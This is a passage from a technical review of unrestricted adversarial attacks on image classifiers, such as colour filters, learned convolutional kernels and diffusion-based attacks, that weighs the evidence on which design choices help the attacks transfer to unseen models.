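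If the three components are uncorrelated in both the photograph and the target, $T$ simply stretches each component by the ratio of the standard deviations. Suppose the photograph has means of 50, 10 and −20 and standard deviations of 10, 5 and 5, while the target has means of 60, 5 and 10 and standard deviations of 15, 5 and 10. The stretch factors are 1.5, 1 and 2. A purplish-blue pixel at (40, 12, −25) becomes

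$$(60 - 1.5 \times 10,\;\; 5 + 1 \times 2,\;\; 10 - 2 \times 5) = (45, 7, 0),$$

which is nearly grey.

The attack makes 50 such recoloured versions at random and keeps the one with the largest margin in favour of a wrong class on the surrogate. It then fine-tunes $T$ with 15 gradient steps, which may change each entry of the matrix by at most 0.2 in total, so the factor of 1.5 in the example could end up between 1.3 and 1.7. The attack repeats the whole procedure ten times with new random draws and returns the most damaging result.

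Every pixel goes through the same map, so if the car and the road start out the same grey, they end up the same colour. Although the attack draws separate colours for the car and the road, the map only has to match the mean and covariance of the mixture, so the car may not receive the colours drawn for it. The map has only 12 numbers, nine in $T$ and three in $\mu_H$, compared with at least 64 in ACE's curve. The extra freedom that Yuan and colleagues describe must therefore lie in how far the colours can move and how the three components can mix.

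Natural Color Fool also keeps searching for the largest margin it can find after the surrogate makes a mistake, whereas several earlier attacks stop at that point. The larger margin should help its adversarial examples cross other models' decision boundaries.

### Natural Color Fool's results

Yuan and colleagues tested the attack using four convolutional surrogates, and the raw error rate on unseen models averaged 54.5%. The table gives the percentage rates for two of the surrogates, with the transfer columns averaged over eight other classifiers.

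| Attack | On ResNet-18 itself | Transfer from ResNet-18 | Transfer from Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 16.1 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| ACE | 99.4 | 21.5 | 20.1 |
| ColorFool | 93.0 | 24.5 | 29.8 |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6 | 34.5 | 18.8 |
| Semantic Adversarial Examples | 93.4 | 37.7 | 39.8 |
| cAdv | 100.0 | 40.6 | 25.1 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9 | 57.0 | 46.8 |

Natural Color Fool has the lowest success rate on ResNet-18 itself but the highest transfer rate. Semantic Adversarial Examples uses only two parameters but can shift hue by a very large amount. Its transfer rate ranks second with Inception-v3 as the source model and third with ResNet-18. Both results fit the idea that large edits transfer better, although the attacks differ in many other ways.

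### Which parts of the attack help?

Yuan and colleagues removed parts of Natural Color Fool to see how much each contributed, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. They also tested a version that recolours each photograph at random from the library without consulting any classifier. These are the raw error rates in percent:

| Version | Inception-v3 | Mean of eight unseen targets |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 19.2 | 11.1 |
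| One random draw from the library | 27.3 | 26.4 |
| Best of 50 draws on the surrogate | 51.6 | 34.3 |
| Best of 50, with restarts | 66.1 | 38.5 |
| Best of 50, with fine-tuning | 70.5 | 40.3 |
| Full attack | 83.8 | 46.8 |

On the unseen targets, random recolouring alone adds 15.3 points of error, choosing the best of 50 draws adds another 8.0, and fine-tuning and restarts together add another 12.5. Random recolouring accounts for about 43% of the error that the full attack adds on these models, but only about 13% on the surrogate.

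Random colours do surprisingly well in the transfer test. Their average success rate of 26.4% is higher than the rates for ACE, ReColorAdv and cAdv on the same eight targets, even though those three attacks use Inception-v3's gradients. Choosing random colours from this library requires no surrogate model. Yuan and colleagues conclude that random colours are ineffective, which is fair for an attack on Inception-v3 itself but not for transfer.

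However, the size of the change cannot be the only thing that matters. Fine-tuning changes $T$ only slightly, and Yuan and colleagues saw almost no difference between example images made with and without it, yet it adds 8.3 points to the full attack's average transfer. Taking the best of 50 draws also allows no larger changes than a single random draw, because both use the same library, though selection with the surrogate may tend to favour the stronger recolourings.

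Another experiment varied the size of the library. With all 150 classes, the attack's error rate on ResNet-50 was 47.6%. With an empty library it was 14.2%, compared with a clean error of 7.5%. The attack therefore added 40.1 points with the library and 6.7 without it. The other four convolutional targets show the same pattern:

| Target | Clean | Empty library | Full library |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16.1 | 24.6 | 57.7 |
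| VGG-19 | 11.4 | 18.6 | 57.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 12.8 | 21.1 | 56.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.9 | 14.8 | 40.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5 | 14.2 | 47.6 |

With an empty library, $T$ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves every colour unchanged, and the attack can change each entry by at most 0.2. The edits are therefore much smaller as well as less varied. The experiment shows that the library is essential, but not whether it helps by offering realistic colours to choose from or by allowing larger changes to the image.

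Yuan and colleagues increased the number of classes in the colour library in steps of 15, and success rose quickly until about 30 classes and then levelled off. This doesn't show whether variety improves transfer, because adding classes mostly lets the attack recolour more of a picture. A class outside the library presumably keeps its original colours. They kept the number of colour styles for each class at 20. Lowering that number while still recolouring every class would have been a better test of variety.

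A researcher could test the effect of size separately by blending each Natural Color Fool image with its original until the average colour change matched ACE's, and then comparing how well the two attacks transfer. The kind of colour change would matter if Natural Color Fool kept its lead, but size would be the better explanation if it lost most of that lead.

*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) gives a reason why a wider range of changes need not improve transfer by itself. It models adversarial images as samples from the product of two probability distributions, one giving higher probability to images that fool the surrogate and the other to images that stay close enough to the original. The samples concentrate where the two overlap, and a different classifier may classify most images in that region correctly.

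Allowing a wider range of edits improves transfer only if the new edits that fool the surrogate are more likely than the old ones to fool the target too. Suppose an attacker can choose from 100 recolourings of a photograph, of which 40 fool the surrogate and 10 of those also fool the target. Picking one of the 40 at random succeeds 25% of the time. If the range grows to 200 recolourings and 100 fool the surrogate, the success rate stays at 25% if 25 of those fool the target, but rises to 60% if 60 do. The random recolourings in Natural Color Fool raise the error of every classifier tested without being optimised against any of them, which suggests that large colour changes often fool both models.

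### Imitating a detail filter

In *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) also attribute better transfer to larger changes, but their attack, FilterFool, mostly changes brightness and fine detail instead of colour. It extends EdgeFool, which trains a small neural network to smooth a photograph. EdgeFool subtracts the smoothed version from the original to isolate the fine detail, then strengthens that detail in the lightness channel without changing the colours.

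FilterFool can imitate several ordinary filters. An attacker chooses a filter, applies it to the photograph $I$ to get $I_e$, and trains a network to produce a similar change $\delta$. The training minimises

$$\|\delta - (I_e - I)\|^2 + 0.01\big(1 - \text{SSIM}(\delta, I_e - I)\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first two terms keep the network's change close to the filter's. The last term pushes the classifier toward a label from the wrong group. Shamsabadi and colleagues sort ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups, one of which contains 130 breeds of dog. The loss lowers the scores of all labels in the correct group and raises the highest score outside it, so mistaking one breed for another is not enough. They report that this loss improves transfer by 8% over the ordinary margin loss.

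FilterFool imitates ordinary image filters closely. When 33 people compared its images with ordinary filtered ones for seven seconds each, they saw no difference in 83% of cases.

The next table gives transfer rates in percent for some of the paper's attacks on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. The rates appear to count changed predictions, because AlexNet mislabels 48.3% of the original photographs, yet DeepFool, a norm-bounded attack, scores only 1.8% on it. They therefore can't be compared with Yuan and colleagues' raw error rates.

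| Attack | ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 to AlexNet | ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FilterFool, log brightness | 16.8 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| FilterFool, gamma correction | 29.2 | 40.2 | 23.7 |
| FilterFool, linear detail | 30.3 | 40.2 | 24.5 |
| FilterFool, nonlinear detail | 40.7 | 52.3 | 33.1 |
| EdgeFool | 35.7 | 51.2 | 27.8 |
| ColorFool | 34.6 | 59.2 | 22.3 |
| Semantic Adversarial Examples | 54.0 | 77.0 | 42.2 |
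| BIM (norm-bounded) | 12.7 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| LL-FGSM (norm-bounded) | 48.3 | 41.4 | 41.8 |

Shamsabadi and colleagues found that transfer rises with filter strength for gamma correction and linear detail enhancement, which have adjustable strength. This is good evidence that the size of the change affects transfer, because only the strength varies, whereas comparing different attacks also varies other parts of the method.

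As with random recolouring, though, much of the effect probably comes from the strong edit itself and not from the surrogate. The ordinary nonlinear detail filter, with no attack, misleads ResNet-50 on 29% of photographs. FilterFool's version, made with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, misleads it on 33.1%, about 4 points more. The attack adds more to the log filter, which brightens dark areas, raising the rate from 6% to 14.6%. That is still less than half the rate for FilterFool's detail filter.

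Comparisons between attacks give less support to the idea that larger changes transfer better. According to Shamsabadi and colleagues, the changes made by ColorFool and Semantic Adversarial Examples vary about five times as much in magnitude as FilterFool's. But ColorFool transfers less well than nonlinear FilterFool between the two ResNets, in both directions, and transfers better only to AlexNet. Changes to fine detail may disturb the ResNets more than colour changes of the same size.

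The results also don't support a general rule that norm limits prevent transfer. LL-FGSM, which is norm-limited, takes one step towards the label to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability. Between the two ResNets, it transfers better than every version of FilterFool in the table, while BIM, which is also norm-limited, transfers poorly.

### Does protecting sensitive colours reduce transfer?

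ColorFool protects some image regions and cAdv uses hints from the original colours to keep their images plausible, but Yuan and colleagues think both restrictions needlessly rule out useful changes.

Unlike ColorFool, Semantic Adversarial Examples has no protected regions. In the FilterFool paper, the two attacks' white-box success rates are within 3 points of each other on each of the three classifiers, but Semantic Adversarial Examples transfers better for all six pairs of models, by 18 to 28 points.

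ColorFool and Semantic Adversarial Examples differ in more than the protected regions. ColorFool's shifts start small, so it often stops at a fairly mild edit, whereas Semantic Adversarial Examples can turn the hue halfway around the colour wheel on its first trial. ColorFool also keeps the lightness of every pixel unchanged. A cleaner test would compare ColorFool with and without its protected regions on unseen models, keeping its other rules the same.

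For cAdv, there is evidence from one attack at two settings. In the ACE paper, Zhao and colleagues took colour hints from eight clusters of the image, which gave the most realistic colours. In the AdvCF paper they used only two clusters, so that fewer original colours guided the result. The success rates from Inception-v3, in percent, were:

| Target | Hints from eight clusters | Hints from two clusters |
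|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 30.1 | 58.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 11.3 | 31.2 |
| VGG-19 | 11.0 | 30.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 13.5 | 34.2 |

The papers may calculate their rates over different images, but that cannot explain the whole increase on ResNet-50. The first rate corresponds to 100 successes on 889 photographs. Even if cAdv had also succeeded on all 111 photographs that the ACE paper leaves out, its rate would have been only 21.1%. If the models and the remaining settings were the same, protecting fewer colours made cAdv transfer far better.

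Freeing more regions did not make the images unacceptable either, at least compared with the alternatives. Online workers in the AdvCF study preferred the version with two clusters to the other three colour attacks. cAdv's protection may therefore reduce transfer more than it improves appearance. But freeing more regions also makes the overall edit larger, so this comparison has the same problem as the one involving Natural Color Fool's library.

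### Newer tests

The assumption that looser limits improve transfer is still common. Pan and colleagues (2026) repeat it when introducing their own unrestricted attack, and recent tests partly support it. Song and colleagues (2026) used Vision Mamba as the surrogate model and found that Natural Color Fool beat ColorFool on all eight target classifiers, by 7 to 18 points. Its advantage over ColorFool, which protects some image regions, therefore extends to newer targets such as ConvNeXt and MambaVision.

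These changes make the images look less realistic. *SCOOTER* (2025) tested three colour attacks directly on a ResNet-50 trained to resist norm-bounded attacks. Natural Color Fool succeeded on 92.2% of images, cAdv on 30.8% and Semantic Adversarial Examples on 14.2%. Participants rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The average rating was −1.69 for Natural Color Fool, −1.67 for cAdv and −1.06 for Semantic Adversarial Examples, compared with around +1 for real photographs. Natural Color Fool takes its colours from real objects, but this evidently does not guarantee a realistic picture, perhaps because one map has to recolour the whole scene. *SCOOTER* reports that the attack often spreads prominent colours across the entire image.

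They suggest that a robust classifier may have forced the attacks to make more obvious changes. This is plausible for attacks that stop at the classifier's first mistake, but less so for Natural Color Fool, which searches for the largest margin and uses the same library whatever the surrogate.

*SCOOTER* also tested transfer to four ordinary classifiers and found almost no rank correlation between how real the images looked to people and how widely they transferred. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that larger edits transfer better, because a large change such as a recoloured blanket can go unnoticed, while a small purple stain on a face is obvious. The test also used images that had already fooled a robust network, so it may have included few mild edits to compare with the strong ones.

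Adversarial Scenario Attack allows much more varied changes than any colour attack because it can combine edits to the background, weather and materials. Yet Song and colleagues describe its transfer only as competitive with that of existing methods. The attack stops at its first plausible success, so it may never use the more extreme combinations that would be most likely to fool other classifiers.

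## Does the way the filter is chosen affect transfer?

A filter's limits determine which images an attacker can make, and a search then picks one of them. Some attacks follow the surrogate's gradients, others try random settings, and a few start from the preset styles in photo apps. The search method strongly affects success on the surrogate, but few studies measure its effect on transfer.

### Gradient descent and random search

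On the surrogate, gradient descent easily beats random search over the same colour curve, as described earlier. More random trials add little to the success rate. In the ACE paper by Zhao and colleagues, ColorFool fooled Inception-v3 on 64.6% of images after 1,000 trials and 65.4% after 1,500, while ACE reached 93.2% in at most 500 gradient steps.

Neither the ACE paper nor the main text of the AdvCF paper tests the random version of the curve on a second classifier. The available transfer results compare different attacks, and there the ranking can reverse. Yuan and colleagues made images on ResNet-18 and tested them on VGG-19, with these raw error rates in percent:

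| Images | Search | ResNet-18 (surrogate) | VGG-19 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 16.1 | 11.4 |
| Semantic Adversarial Examples | Random | 93.4 | 46.9 |
| ACE | Gradient | 99.4 | 26.0 |

ACE is stronger on the surrogate, but on VGG-19 it adds only 14.6 points of error, while the random hue shifts add 35.5. Yuan and colleagues tested both attacks from six surrogates on eight unseen targets each, and the random shifts did better on all 48 pairs, by 3.7 to 29.8 points.

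The two attacks make edits of very different sizes, so these results don't show that random search transfers better. Half a turn of the colour wheel changes the red value of the orange pixel in the earlier example by nearly 180 levels out of 255. ACE's penalty favours mild curves, and its largest pixel change averaged 46 levels in the original tests. Yuan and colleagues also say that the hue attack tends to distort the colours of the whole image because its range is unbounded. A gradient search allowed to make equally large edits might transfer as well or better.

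Search method doesn't consistently predict how well other attacks transfer either. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the gradient-based cAdv and ReColorAdv both transfer better than ColorFool on average. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ColorFool transfers better than both.

AdvCF and ColorFool are a somewhat better pair to compare, because they transferred about equally well in the AdvCF paper. AdvCF led by 28.5 points on the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues report that AdvCF took 12 seconds per image and ColorFool 40, and workers in their user study somewhat preferred AdvCF's images. Using gradients may therefore have made the attack faster and its images slightly better looking at a similar transfer rate, but the two filters also differ in the changes they can make to an image.

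ColorFool fooled AlexNet more often than it fooled Inception-v3, its surrogate. If both rates were measured on the same images, at least 9.4% of the photographs fooled AlexNet but not Inception-v3. Because ColorFool's colour shifts grow with each trial, a photograph that never fools the surrogate would end up with some of the largest shifts, which could still fool a weaker network.

The edits can differ in size even when both searches use the same filter. Suppose a random search draws each of ACE's parameters uniformly between 0 and 1 and rescales them to add up to 1. With four pieces, the curve typically shifts a mid-grey by roughly 40 levels. With 64 pieces, the high and low draws largely cancel out, and the typical shift is only about 9 levels. Random search may have done worse with more pieces partly because the edits were milder, and not only because there were more combinations.

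The ablation of Natural Color Fool comes closest to a controlled comparison. Fine-tuning by gradient added 6.0 points of error on unseen models, while restarts, which amount to 450 more random draws, added 4.2. Gradients therefore seem to help transfer too, but much less than their advantage on the surrogate would suggest.

### Several surrogates at once

An attacker with several surrogates can look for one filter that fools them all. Yuan and colleagues do this by fusing logits, a method they take from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), a paper on norm-bounded noise. If $Z^{(m)}(x')_i$ is the raw score that surrogate $m$ gives to class $i$, the fused score is a weighted average over the $M$ surrogates:

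$$\bar{Z}(x')_i = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, Z^{(m)}(x')_i, \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m = 1.$$

The attack then computes its margin loss from the fused scores as if they came from a single network. If an edit changes the scores of only one of three equally weighted surrogates, it affects the loss a third as much as it would with that surrogate alone, so the search favours edits that work on several networks.

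Fusing also favours edits that cause the same mistake in every surrogate. Suppose one surrogate scores a picture of a dog 6 for "dog", 7 for "cat" and 2 for "fox", while another scores it 6, 2 and 7. Both are wrong, but the averages are 6, 4.5 and 4.5, so the fused prediction is still "dog" and the search continues. An untargeted attacker doesn't need the surrogates to agree on a wrong label, but a mistake they share may be more likely to occur in another network.

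Yuan and colleagues tested Natural Color Fool with ResNet-18, VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2, first separately and then together. The raw error rates on five unseen targets, in percent, were:

| Surrogate | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | XCiT-N12 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 7.9 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 5.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 55.3 | 66.7 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 32.8 |
| VGG-19 | 53.6 | 64.3 | 56.5 | 53.5 | 30.7 |
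| MobileNet-v2 | 54.4 | 66.2 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 32.6 |
| All three | 63.5 | 71.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 | 37.0 |
| Gain over the best single surrogate | 8.2 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

The ensemble beats even the best single surrogate on every target, though an attacker could not identify that surrogate in advance. The smallest gain, on ViT-S, is 32 of 1,000 photographs. It would be statistically significant by McNemar's test unless the two attacks gave different results on more than 266 photographs.

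This evidence is less confounded than the comparisons between attacks, because only the surrogates change while the filter and its colour library stay the same. Results with the three single surrogates differed by at most 3.5 points on any target, so adding surrogates helped more than choosing the best one.

All three surrogates are convolutional, but the gains on the transformers (ViT-S, XCiT-N12 and DeiT-S) are about as large as the gain on ResNet-50. DeiT-S is still by far the hardest target. Yuan and colleagues did not report results for an ensemble that includes a transformer, which might work better against DeiT-S.

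Ensembles have also made targeted attacks possible with norm-bounded noise, as in the 2016 tests by Liu and colleagues. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* made targeted noise on six networks at a time and tested it on a seventh. Normally trained networks gave the chosen label more than 10% of the time, but the method was ineffective against adversarially trained ones. The ensemble tests of Natural Color Fool were all untargeted.

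### Preset photo filters

An attacker could skip the search and apply a ready-made style from a photo app. Zhao and colleagues tried two popular Instagram styles, Nashville and Toaster, in the AdvCF paper. They also ran AdvCF with the style guidance mentioned earlier, which pulls the result towards the styled photograph $x_{\text{enh}}$:

$$\min_\theta \; f\big(F_\theta(x)\big) + 0.0001\,\big\|F_\theta(x) - x_{\text{enh}}\big\|_2^2.$$

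Here $f$ is again the margin loss and $F_\theta$ the colour curve. The classifier's accuracy, in percent, was:

| Style | Original | Preset alone | AdvCF guided by the preset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville | 95.1 | 86.2 | 8.7 |
| Toaster | 95.1 | 87.8 | 8.5 |

The presets alone lowered the classifier's accuracy by 8.9 and 7.3 points, and the optimised versions lowered it by more than 86. Similar-looking styles can therefore have very different effects on the network the attacker optimises against.

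How similar the images look depends on the weight of 0.0001, which Zhao and colleagues chose without tuning. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the squared distance sums over all 268,203 values, an image that differs from the preset by 0.1 everywhere incurs a penalty of about 0.27. The preset therefore guides the colours only loosely, since a gain of about 0.27 in the logit margin would offset a difference of about 25 levels in every value.

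Zhao and colleagues do not report whether the guided images fool other classifiers. A plain preset needs no surrogate, so its effect on an unseen model would be a useful baseline for the guided version. The preset alone could account for much of the guided version's effect, as random recolouring did for Natural Color Fool.

### One evolved sequence for every image

Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, combine presets. They imitate five Instagram filters: Clarendon, Juno, Reyes, Gingham and Lark. Each has an intensity $\alpha$, which controls the effect itself, such as how much Juno brings out reds and yellows. Each also has a strength $s$, which blends the filtered image $x^*$ with the image $x$ that went into the filter:

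$$(1 - s)\,x + s\,x^*.$$

The attack applies the filters one after another, so their order matters. It searches for the order and the ten numbers with two nested evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidates and improve it by recombination, random change and selection. The outer algorithm joins the beginning of one filter sequence to the end of another and sometimes swaps in a different filter. For each new sequence, the inner algorithm tunes the intensities and strengths. The search then tests each candidate on a batch of 100 images and keeps the ten best candidates.

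Candidate filters are judged on how many of the network's predictions they change and how well they avoid detection by Feature Squeezing. This defence simplifies an image by reducing its colour levels and smoothing it, then flags the original if the network's output changes too much. Measuring both criteria requires only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

In the main experiments, the attack uses each of the five filters exactly once. There are only 120 possible orders, so most of the search must be over the ten numbers. Sequences of five filters worked better than shorter ones. With one version of the inner algorithm, success on the optimisation images was 46.5% for three filters, 43.5% for four and 70% for five. This may be another effect of edit size, since five filters can change an image more than three.

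The attack is "universal" in that it applies the same filter sequence, with the same settings, to every image. Baia and colleagues found the sequence using 200 CIFAR-10 images and tested it on the other 9,800 in the test set. It changed 63.7% and 63.8% of predictions with the two evolutionary inner algorithms, and 56.3% with a simpler one that changed the settings at random and kept the better version. Feature Squeezing detected fewer than 5% of the successful images, but the search had optimised against that same detector.

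All of these results come from the network that the attack queried, a small convolutional classifier. The sequence carries over to new photographs, but Baia and colleagues did not test it on a second network and left other architectures to future work. They call the setting black-box because the attacker sees only the network's outputs, so the 63.8% is a query-attack result, not a transfer rate.

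A filter sequence shared across images might well transfer better than a filter fitted to each image, because it has to work on many images and so cannot rely on a quirk in how one network classifies a single image. Testing this would require tuning the same presets in both ways, separately for each image and jointly for all images, and then applying them to unseen classifiers.

### A shared convolutional filter

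In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) did test a shared filter on other networks, though their filter alters fine texture rather than colour. A convolutional filter, or kernel, is a small grid of weights that slides over the image. At each position, it multiplies a pixel and its neighbours by the weights and adds up the results. Using one 3-by-3 kernel for each of the three colour channels gives 27 weights in total.

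The attack adds the kernel's output to the photograph, so the new image is $x + x * k$, where $*$ stands for convolution. To find the kernel, Warnecke and Rieck minimise

$$-\sum_{x \in D} \ell\big(x + x * k,\; f(x)\big) + \lambda \|k\|_2^2.$$

Here $\ell$ is the network's loss relative to $f(x)$, the label it gave the unmodified image, and $D$ is a set of up to 3,000 training photographs. The minus sign makes the search raise the loss. The other term keeps the weights small, which limits the visible change. The kernel starts with random values, and gradient descent improves it over 25 passes through the photographs. Attacking a new image then takes one convolution and no access to any network.

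One of the kernels for ResNet-50, scaled so that the largest magnitude is 1, has a centre weight of −1.00, side weights of about 0.80 and corner weights of about −0.53. The weights add up to only 0.10, so they nearly cancel out on a plain wall and change it little. They strongly change an area where neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark. The kernel is therefore more like FilterFool's detail filters than ACE's colour curve.

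Warnecke and Rieck made one set of kernels for each of VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, then tested each set on all three networks with 5,000 other photographs. They report each success rate as a percentage of the rate achieved by the set made for the target network. A lower peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a stronger edit.

| Filter made on | PSNR | VGG-13 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
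| VGG-13 | 20 | 100% | 102% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 93% | 100% | 82% |
| Inception-v3 | 20 | 86% | 69% | 100% |
| VGG-13 | 30 | 100% | 98% | 102% |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| Inception-v3 | 30 | 91% | 75% | 100% |

At a PSNR near 20, the success rate of a filter made on another network is, on average, 88% of the rate for a filter made on the target itself. The VGG filter reaches 102% on ResNet, probably because its edit is slightly stronger, with a PSNR of 19.9 compared with 20.3 for the ResNet filter. At a PSNR near 30, the average falls to 78%, but only because the ResNet filter transfers much less well. The other two filters transfer about as well as before or better, so weakening the edit does not always reduce transfer.

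A relative rate can be high even if the attack seldom works. The absolute rates are unclear, because the abstract gives a range of 30% to 80% for 3-by-3 filters and the introduction gives 45% to 94%. The paper reports that the Inception filter succeeds almost three times as often on ResNet-50 as on Inception-v3. If that refers to a PSNR of 20 and the rate on Inception-v3 is at least 30%, the rate on ResNet-50 is close to 90%. The table puts this at 69% of the rate for ResNet-50's own filter, so that filter would have to succeed about 130% of the time. At least one of these figures must be wrong or refer to a different setting. The paper has the letters X and Y in place of two other results, so it may be an unfinished draft.

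The relative rates should be compared with a baseline above zero, because an edit of this size causes mistakes even when the filter is untrained. Warnecke and Rieck first subtracted the edges found by a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector from 1973. A kernel trained on 1,000 photographs succeeded twice as often as the Sobel filter on ResNet-50 and three times as often on Inception-v3, so an untrained filter would have scored very roughly 50% and 33% in the table. The transfer rates of 82% and 96% on Inception-v3 are far above its 33% baseline, but the Inception filter's 69% on ResNet-50 is closer to the 50% baseline there.

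Warnecke and Rieck attribute the good transfer to the size of the filter, since 27 weights can hardly store details of a particular network. But each filter also had to work on many photographs, which could also explain the transfer. ACE's curve may have only 64 parameters, yet it transfers poorly when the attacker fits it to each image. Fitting a separate filter to each photograph would show which explanation is right.

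Under a 5-by-5 kernel at a PSNR near 30, ResNet-50 labelled 39.1% of the successful adversarial images "window screen". The kernel may add a fine mesh to nearly every picture. Other networks trained on ImageNet have presumably learned that texture too, which could also help the attack transfer.

The stronger setting, a PSNR of 20, degrades the images considerably. The root-mean-square change is 25.5 levels out of 255, more than any attack with a limit of 16 levels can produce. ACE changed its images by about 20 levels on the same measure, but it shifted colours smoothly, whereas the kernel alters fine detail. Warnecke and Rieck call the changes "hardly noticeable" in the introduction, but later concede that they are more visible at 20 and include spots of blur. At 30, where the change is about 8 levels, they judge the difference imperceptible, though they did not ask viewers.

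The 2026 study targeted VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, whose designs are all about a decade old, and none is a transformer. The results therefore provide no evidence about newer networks such as ConvNeXt or MambaVision, which resisted colour filters much better than ResNet-50 did.

### Tested and untested choices

A fair test of any of these choices would change only that choice, keep the size of the edit fixed and measure the result on an unseen classifier. Few of the experiments come close to meeting all three conditions. In the table, "surrogate only" includes tests on a model that the attacker queried.

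| Choice | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient or random search on the same colour curve | Tested on the surrogate only | Gradients clearly better for ACE and AdvCF |
| Gradient steps or more random draws in Natural Color Fool | Tested for transfer | Gains of 6.0 and 4.2 points |
| One or several surrogates | Tested for transfer | Three surrogates beat the best single one by 3.2 to 8.2 points |
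| Plain preset or a filter guided by it | Tested on the surrogate only | Accuracy of 86.2% and 87.8% with presets, 8.7% and 8.5% with guided filters |
| Evolutionary or random tuning of presets | Tested on the surrogate only | About 64% and 56% of predictions changed |
| Shared convolutional filter | Tested for transfer | 69% to 102% of the rate of the target's own filter at a PSNR near 20, on three older networks |
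| Per-image or shared version of the same filter | Untested | – |
| Stopping at the first mistake or continuing past it, with the same colour filter | Untested | Only pixel-noise results suggest that continuing helps |

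## Do attacks built on diffusion models transfer better than filters?

Recent attacks built on diffusion models transfer better on average than every colour attack they were compared with. Their advantage varies widely between papers, and some of it comes from techniques that a filter attack could also use. A diffusion attack can also change what the photograph shows, so a misclassification counts as a success only if the image still shows the same object.

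### Encoding, steering and decoding

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to predict the noise in a noisy image. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often in 50 steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model, does this on a latent, a compressed version of the image. An encoder turns pixels into a latent, and a decoder turns it back.

Write $z_0$ for the latent of a clean image and $\epsilon$ for random noise. The noisy latent at step $t$ is

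$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. The network's prediction $\hat\epsilon$ gives an estimate of the clean latent:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

DDIM, a common way of running the model, mixes this estimate with slightly less of the predicted noise to get $z_{t-1}$, then repeats.

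Suppose a latent value is 1.0, the noise is 0.5 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64. The noisy value is $0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1$, and correctly predicting the noise recovers 1.0. If an attacker raises the noisy value to 1.2 and the predicted noise stays the same, the estimate becomes 1.125. In practice the prediction changes too, and the change can spread to other parts of the picture.

The attacker encodes a photograph and runs the DDIM steps backwards to get a noisy latent from which the diffusion model can approximately rebuild the photograph. The attacker then rebuilds the photograph, passes the result to the surrogate classifier and uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the noisy latent. After several rounds, the decoder produces the finished image.

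Stable Diffusion's latent has 3,136 values for a 224-by-224 photograph, while Natural Color Fool's colour map has 12, but the kind of change matters more than the number of values. A colour map can turn a school bus purple but cannot move its windows, whereas a diffusion attack can alter outlines, textures and backgrounds. The diffusion model's training makes the result likely to look plausible, but doesn't guarantee that it still shows the same bus.

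### The attacks of 2023

Two methods from 2023 became the usual baselines. Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack (ACA) adjusts the noisy latent with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. Computing an exact gradient through 50 denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so ACA multiplies the gradient at the final latent by a constant instead. DiffAttack disturbs the diffusion model's cross-attention, which links words in the prompt to parts of the image. To preserve the layout, it keeps the self-attention, which links parts of the image to one another, close to the original.

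Later papers found that ACA and DiffAttack both transferred better than the filter Natural Color Fool. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error on unseen models of 57.4% for ACA and 39.6% for Natural Color Fool. DiffAttack's average lead in *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) was smaller, at 3.5 to 8.7 points depending on the surrogate.

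### Three newer designs

Adversary Preferences Alignment (APA), a method by Jiang and colleagues, separates preserving the photograph from fooling the classifier. It first trains a LoRA, a small set of extra weights for the diffusion model, on the photograph being attacked. The tuned model then tends to rebuild that photograph even from a perturbed latent.

APA then attacks in ten rounds. In each, it adds the surrogate's gradient $g$ to a running total $m$ and moves every latent value by a fixed step $\mu$:

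$$m \leftarrow m + \frac{g}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad z_T \leftarrow z_T + \mu\,\mathrm{sign}(m).$$

APA also uses the surrogate to steer each of the last ten denoising steps. To avoid fitting the surrogate too closely, it averages gradients over blends of intermediate and final images, with random resizing, padding and brightness changes. The APA-SG version uses ACA's gradient shortcut, while APA-GC computes the full gradient over ten steps instead of 50.

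ScoreAdv starts from random noise instead of an encoded photograph. At each step, the diffusion model pulls the image towards its true class, while the surrogate's gradient pulls it towards a chosen wrong class. A saliency map marks the areas the classifier relies on most to recognize the true class. In those areas, ScoreAdv blends in a noisy copy of a reference photograph, which should help preserve the subject.

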